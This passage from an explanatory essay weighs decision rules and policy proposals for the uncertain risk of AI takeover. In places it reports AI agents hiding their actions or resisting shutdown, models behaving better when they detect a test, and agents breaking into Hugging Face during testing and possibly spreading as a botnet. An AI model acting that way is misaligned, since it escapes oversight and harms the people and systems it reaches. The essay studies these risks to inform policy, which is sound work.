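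The rule's result also depends heavily on the reference class. Alexander counters with about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one. If each counts as an extinction, the rule gives a probability of 13 in 14, or 93%. That comparison is doubtful as well, because some of the earlier species probably evolved into the later ones.

A writer in The American Conservative is becoming less sceptical, which is reasonable. Past false alarms should make people more sceptical at first, but shouldn't stop them from looking at new evidence.

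### Why not fear an alien invasion?

If we should worry about an AI takeover because nobody can rule it out, a sceptic can ask why we shouldn't worry just as much about an alien invasion, which nobody can rule out either. The formula seems to make this problem worse. By the same reasoning, perhaps we shouldn't even drop a pencil, since any argument that it is safe to do so might also have a flaw.

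Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way a falling pencil could destroy the world. Not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. Similarly, without any sign of aliens, we can't tell which of our actions would make an invasion more or less likely.

The possibilities don't cancel out so neatly for AI. Companies are openly trying to build systems more capable than people. There is a proposed mechanism for a takeover, though it has gaps, and the incidents of 2026 provided some evidence about parts of it. Cowen can fairly reply that giving up AI is also dangerous, since AI might prevent other disasters. But people can usefully argue about how large each of these dangers is, which they can't do with the pencil.

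Another answer, from *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), is that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This isn't enough by itself, because anyone can claim a high probability, as Narayanan and Kapoor's imaginary forecaster did about aliens.

People can examine the reasons for concern about AI and test some of them. Michael Vermeer of RAND, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because they all rely on critical assumptions that nobody can test. He is right about the last steps, since no experiment can show whether everyone would die. But researchers can already test whether an agent hides its actions or resists shutdown. Being able to run such tests is enough reason to take AI more seriously than an invasion by aliens nobody has seen, but not enough to establish whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

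### Who has to prove what?

In January 1986 the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather. They had no large trials to cite and couldn't prove that the launch would fail. It went ahead, and all seven people on board died. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares the engineers' position with that of people who warn about AI. Its principle is that the worse the possible disaster, the less proof people should need before they take a warning seriously.

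Demanding proof of danger can also make a lack of research falsely reassuring. Alexander recalls that early in the Covid pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people, when nobody had studied whether it could. In evidence theory terms, Belief in human-to-human transmission was low, but its Plausibility was high. Weak evidence for an AI takeover likewise shows only that Belief in it is low. Dismissing the risk outright requires evidence that makes its Plausibility low.

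People who claim to know more should have to prove more, so estimates of 0% and 99% need the strongest arguments. Someone who estimates 2% or 20% should also have reasons, but can admit that they might be wrong. Gowers asks only that people who dismiss the risk with a first-layer argument learn the standard replies and answer them, and he doesn't defend any particular estimate. It is fair to ask the same of people who raise the alarm, so anyone who relies on instrumental convergence should be able to answer Thorstad's objections.

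Working at an AI company doesn't remove that obligation. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes journalists for being awed by insiders' numbers and ignoring outside critics. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, treats Jacob Coxon's warning more carefully. He rejects extinction by 2030 but thinks AI poses many real risks. He accepts Coxon's account of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but regards some of Coxon's other claims as speculation.

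In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) still calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", but he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously. He wants independent oversight, legal accountability and human control, as do many people who think extinction is much more likely than he does.

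## What should be done while the answer is unknown?

Steven Pinker and people who expect a catastrophe can agree on independent oversight of AI because choosing a policy rarely requires knowing the exact probability of a catastrophe. It is usually enough to know whether the risk is above some threshold, which depends on the policy's downsides and how much it helps.

### How much precision a decision needs

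Suppose an existential catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A safety measure that removes a tenth of the risk saves 0.1 × *p* × *L* on average. If the measure costs 0.1% of *L*, then *L* cancels, and the measure is worth taking whenever *p* is above 1%.

If we count only the roughly eight billion people alive now, a loss of 0.1% is as bad as eight million deaths. A measure that causes this loss but removes a tenth of the extinction risk would save eight million lives on average if the risk is 1%, just enough to offset the loss. It would save 200 million if the risk is 25%, but only 800,000 if the risk is 0.1%. So people whose estimates range from just over 1% to 25% don't need to settle their differences before adopting the measure, but anyone whose estimate is below 1% should reject it.

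The threshold moves with the quality of the measure:

| Share of the risk the measure removes | Worth a cost of 0.1% if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| Half | 0.2% |
| A tenth | 1% |
| A hundredth | 10% |
| None | Never |

Finding out whether a measure works can therefore matter as much as finding out how large the risk is. A measure that adds to the risk isn't worth taking at any value of *p*.

The *p* in this calculation has to be the risk without the measure. A reader's comment under *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* illustrates this with an asteroid on course for the Earth. If people were certain to deflect it, the risk would be nearly zero, but it would be a mistake to cancel the attempt for that reason. The reader doubts that anyone can define such a baseline for AI, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway. This makes it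 hard to estimate a single p(doom), but a government choosing between two policies only needs to estimate the difference in risk between them.

### Rules for people who won't name a probability

Decision theorists have also proposed rules for people who don't trust any single probability. The first step, which is uncontroversial, is to rule out any policy if another does at least as well in every possible case and better in some. The next step is to choose among the remaining policies. Dominitz and Manski (2025) call this choice fundamentally difficult in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, because the best policy in one case is usually not the best in another.

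An invented example shows how the rules differ. A government can let companies build advanced AI at full speed, slow them down or halt them, but it doesn't know whether that AI would stay under human control. The table scores each policy in both cases, with 100 for the full benefits of AI and −1,000 for a permanent loss of control. Regret is how far a policy's score falls below the best score possible in the same case.

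| Policy | Score if AI would stay under control | Score if it would escape | Regret if it would stay | Regret if it would escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | −1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Slow down | 90 | −60 | 10 | 60 |
| Halt | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

The −60 comes from assuming that the extra time gives people a 94% chance of discovering the danger and stopping, which leaves a 6% chance of losing 1,000.

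Someone willing to put a probability on AI escaping can compare the options' average scores, or expected values. Full speed is best if that probability is below about 1%, slowing down is best from there to about 54%, and halting is best above that. A very rough probability is good enough here, although critics usually object that this rule needs a probability nobody can justify. Dominitz and Manski call strong beliefs that lack a credible basis "incredible certitude."

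Maximin ignores probabilities and selects the policy with the best worst case. The worst cases are −1,000, −60 and 0, so it selects a halt. The statistician Leonard Savage objected in 1951 that this was too pessimistic. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) identifies a more specific fault, that one disaster scenario can determine the choice even when the choice hardly affects the disaster. Suppose full speed and a halt were the only options, and a halt improved the bad case only from −1,000 to −999. Maximin would still select the halt, even though full speed would score 80 points more if AI stayed under control.

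The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a milder version in 1989 for people who can give a range of probabilities. The decision-maker finds each policy's lowest average score across the range, then chooses the policy for which that score is highest. If the range is 1% to 25%, the lowest averages are −175 for full speed, 52.5 for slowing down and 15 for a halt, so slowing down wins. If the government extends the range to 60%, a halt wins because its lowest average is 8, compared with 0 for slowing down. Only the top of the range matters in this example, so the most alarmed adviser whom the government takes seriously decides the policy.

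Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regrets are 1,000, 60 and 80, so the choice is slowing down, at 60. Maximin gives a different answer because it depends only on each policy's worst outcome, while minimax regret also counts the benefits that a halt would give up. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they agree only in special cases. Infrastructure planners use minimax regret under the name "least worst regret".

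The trouble with regret is that it depends on which other policies are on the list. Suppose an adviser suggests a halt combined with a huge defence programme, which would score 40 if AI would escape and −20 if it wouldn't. Slowing down would then fall short of the best policy by 100 points if AI would escape, so its largest regret rises to 100. The largest regret for a plain halt stays at 80, and for the new plan it is 120. To minimise its largest regret, the government should therefore switch from slowing down to a plain halt because somebody proposed a plan that it rejects. It is hard to see why a rejected proposal should change the choice between the other two.

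All these rules start from a list of possible cases, which may leave out the one that happens. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, suggest giving each case a weight between 0 and 1 for how possible it is. Unlike probabilities, the weights don't have to add up to 1. A planner multiplies the regret in each case by its weight. In the example, if the case where AI stays under control has a weight of 1, slowing down remains the best policy until the weight of the other case drops below 0.01. They also allow for a case that nobody has described, as long as the planner can set limits on how good or bad it might be.

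Weighting each case's score by its plausibility doesn't work well with maximin. If every score is positive, a tiny weight shrinks a far-fetched case's score towards zero and makes it look like the worst case. The case the planner takes least seriously can then determine the policy.

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a more practical approach called robust decision making. They use a computer to test a plan in thousands of possible futures, look for what the failures have in common, then revise the plan and test it again. They prefer a plan that does tolerably well in most futures to one that is ideal in a few, and they often add warning signs that would trigger a change of course. In the example, this method would show that slowing down fails when rivals don't slow down or when people learn little in the extra time. A better plan might be to slow down now, prepare for a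 halt and agree in advance on what would trigger it.

Water managers have used this approach on the Colorado River, where they have decent models of rainfall and demand, but nobody has a comparable model of AI development. Analysts also have to decide which futures to include and what counts as failure, and a plan that works in thousands of futures can still fail in one they didn't think of.

### Can precaution forbid everything?

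Under the precautionary principle, which governments endorsed at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, a lack of full scientific certainty isn't a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) discusses how this principle of international law applies to AI. It classifies AI as a risk where scientists disagree about whether there is any threat at all, and concludes that such a risk could, in theory, require precautionary regulation.

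The Rio version of the precautionary principle rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction but doesn't specify how much to do. Stronger versions require whoever introduces a technology to prove that it is safe. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that a principle forbidding any step that might cause serious harm would forbid both regulating and doing nothing, since both carry risks. A ban on nuclear power, for example, might lead a country to burn more coal, which also kills people. He thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

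His objection applies to AI. A government could use the precautionary principle to justify banning advanced AI, because it might lose control of the technology, or allowing it, because a ban might delay cures for diseases or leave the technology to a more reckless country. The government therefore can't choose between the two using the principle alone.

In his 2020 article *Maximin*, Sunstein calls choosing the option with the least bad worst case a terrible idea for most regulation. But he accepts that this rule can make sense when the worst case is catastrophic and officials can't assign probabilities to the outcomes. The case for it weakens if removing the danger would be very expensive or would give up very large gains. He adds that a new technology may also offer a small or unknown chance of a "miracle", an extremely good outcome.

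An AI takeover would be catastrophic enough for Sunstein's reasoning to apply, and many people think nobody can put a probability on it. Whether the sacrifice is acceptable depends on the measure. Paying for outside inspectors at a handful of companies is cheap, so his reasoning supports it. It gives much less support to a worldwide halt, which would delay AI's major benefits as well as the disaster.

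### Is this Pascal's mugging?

Some people suspect the argument for precaution relies entirely on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that a person should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything they would give up for it.

Philosophers discuss a version without infinities, which Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging". A stranger asks you for $10 and promises to use magic to bring you $100 million tomorrow. If you think there is a one-in-a-million chance he is telling the truth, the offer is worth $100 on average. If you lower your estimate to one in a trillion, he can raise his offer to a thousand trillion dollars. Anyone who cares only about expected value, and sets no limit on how good an outcome can be, will eventually hand over the $10.

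The measure in the break-even example breaks even at a probability of 1%, which isn't tiny. Far fewer than 1% of homes catch fire in a given year, yet most people consider home insurance reasonable. The example also doesn't rely on an enormous loss, since it counts only people who are alive now.

The worry becomes serious when we count future generations. If a catastrophe would also prevent the births of a thousand times as many people as are alive today, the same measure is worth taking at a risk of about 0.001%. With a billion times as many, the threshold drops to about one in 100 billion, and almost any frightening story would justify the expense. The objection therefore applies to people who put the risk at one in a million but want drastic action for the sake of trillions of future lives, and not to people who put it at 5%.

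Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1% risk to billions of people would justify drastic policies, perhaps even stopping AI development, so they insist on knowing where the 1% comes from. This differs from the Pascal's mugging objection.

### Waiting, and what it costs

People couldn't try again after an AI takeover, as Hinton points out in the *Guardian* interview quoted by Common Dreams. This matters even to someone who expects AI to turn out well. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed the choice of whether to develop wilderness. People who leave it alone can still develop it later, but they can't restore it after building on it. So if they expect to learn more about its value, waiting can be worthwhile even when development looks beneficial on average.

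Slowing down helps only if people learn something in the extra time. In the earlier table, it gives up 10 points if AI would have stayed under control, so it must offer a good enough chance of discovering the danger if there is one. Someone who puts the probability that AI would escape at 10% should prefer slowing down to full speed if that chance is above 9%. The chance would have to be above 3% for someone who puts the probability of escape at 25%, and above 99% for someone who puts it at 1%.

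Delay would also cause irreversible losses. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent a third of those deaths, its arriving a year late would mean about 20 million more deaths. That is 0.25% of the eight billion people alive now, so if only their lives are counted, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would need the delay to remove more than a fortieth of it, while even removing all of the risk wouldn't be enough for someone who puts it at 0.2%.

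This calculation treats every death as equally bad. Most people who die of disease are old, while extinction would kill children too, so counting years of life lost instead would favour delay. Counting future generations would favour it even more. However, the figure of a third of all deaths is a guess, and AI might help to prevent other disasters.

Sceptics want governments to wait for evidence before they regulate AI, while Hinton wants companies to wait before they release it. A government can repeal an unnecessary law, but nobody could undo an AI takeover. Even so, regulating too early could do lasting harm, because a country that loses its technological lead may not get it back. Waiting to regulate also has a problem known as the evidence dilemma, which is that clear proof of danger may arrive too late to use.

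### What each policy has to assume

Hindustan Times' *‘0 per cent chance’* quotes Jensen Huang as saying "We should go as fast as we can", although he adds that companies should never ship unsafe products. Going as fast as possible follows easily if the risk is zero and, on the scores in the table, also follows for any risk below about 1%. Someone with a higher estimate could agree with Huang only if they believed that slowing down does little good or is impossible.

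Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Nobody needs to settle on a probability to support such policies. One example is repairing security flaws in hospitals and power stations, which human hackers also attack. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting AI development because they think restrictions are likely to increase existential risk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that keeping powerful models in the hands of a few companies concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

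If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions increase the risk, even someone with a p(doom) of 50% should oppose restrictions. But one reader responded that, because the risk is uncertain, policies should also do more good than harm if it turns out to be high. Better security would do more good than harm in that case, but it might still be far too little. Suppose the risk is 10% and good security removes a tenth of it. The remaining 9% would justify much more expensive measures, if any of them worked. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have to assume either that the risk is low or that none of the stronger measures would help.

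Hinton would put the burden of proof on the companies. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reports that in the *Guardian* interview he proposes something like the US Food and Drug Administration. Before releasing a model, a company would have to give an independent authority very good statistical evidence that it does more good than harm. He compares the present approach, which lets companies release a product first and leaves people to sue afterwards, to thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, he also supports a plan from Finland's president and 32 other countries for compulsory testing and independent safety assessments of the most advanced models.

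Relying on tests before release assumes that they can reveal the danger. Drug trials are good at finding common side effects but often miss rare ones. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular harm, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. Because patients take a drug independently, doctors can notice a rare harm in a few of them and regulators can withdraw the drug. A single AI takeover might leave no chance to correct the mistake. Unlike a drug, an AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better during the test.

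A licence to release a model also does not cover the period before release. The July agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. The containment standards that Hinton and Bengio called for in October would address this better. Hinton went further on CNN, where he came closer to proposing a halt than a drug-style regulator. He said it would be foolish to keep developing these systems before people understand how to live with them.

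In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development without stopping it. He says he has changed his mind since the summer because AI now does much of the work of building better AI, and because the Hugging Face incident showed what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

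He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models a "gold mine of insight", so he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is Arrow and Fisher's argument, and it correctly ties the value of a delay to what people can learn from it.

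His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic has committed to the first step. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to stop China from taking the lead, by restricting its access to advanced chips and preventing the theft of models.

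Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what people do and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He says the right choices can make it very small. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if careful work and moderate caution are enough to make the risk acceptable.

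The length of the slowdown matters too. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals for legislation include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. For now, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the total delay over six more generations of models. Waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between one year and a year and a half, which is about how long Amodei says people need. The real delay would probably be shorter in both cases, because the company could keep working with its older models.

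Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks the proposal is closer to 85. He thinks the only safe option is to stop. But a driver who stops in fog loses very little, and Amodei thinks stopping AI development would be impossible and undesirable.

The scores in the table help show where they disagree. If the risk is 10%, slowing down beats a halt only if it gives people more than a 37% chance of discovering the danger in time. If the risk is 25%, that chance has to be more than 79%. Amodei has put the chance that things go really badly at 25%, so to prefer slowing down he needs to be confident that the extra time will be enough, unless he thinks a halt would fail.

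Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think a halt could work. Their 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets out a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, less than developers had already used for some models in 2025, and would keep all but small groups of AI chips in monitored buildings. They point out that people routinely take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely than 10% and would kill millions of times fewer people.

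They acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian power. The treaty also depends on two rival governments agreeing and being able to check on each other. The table scores a halt at 0 if AI would escape control, which assumes that nobody builds it in secret. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.
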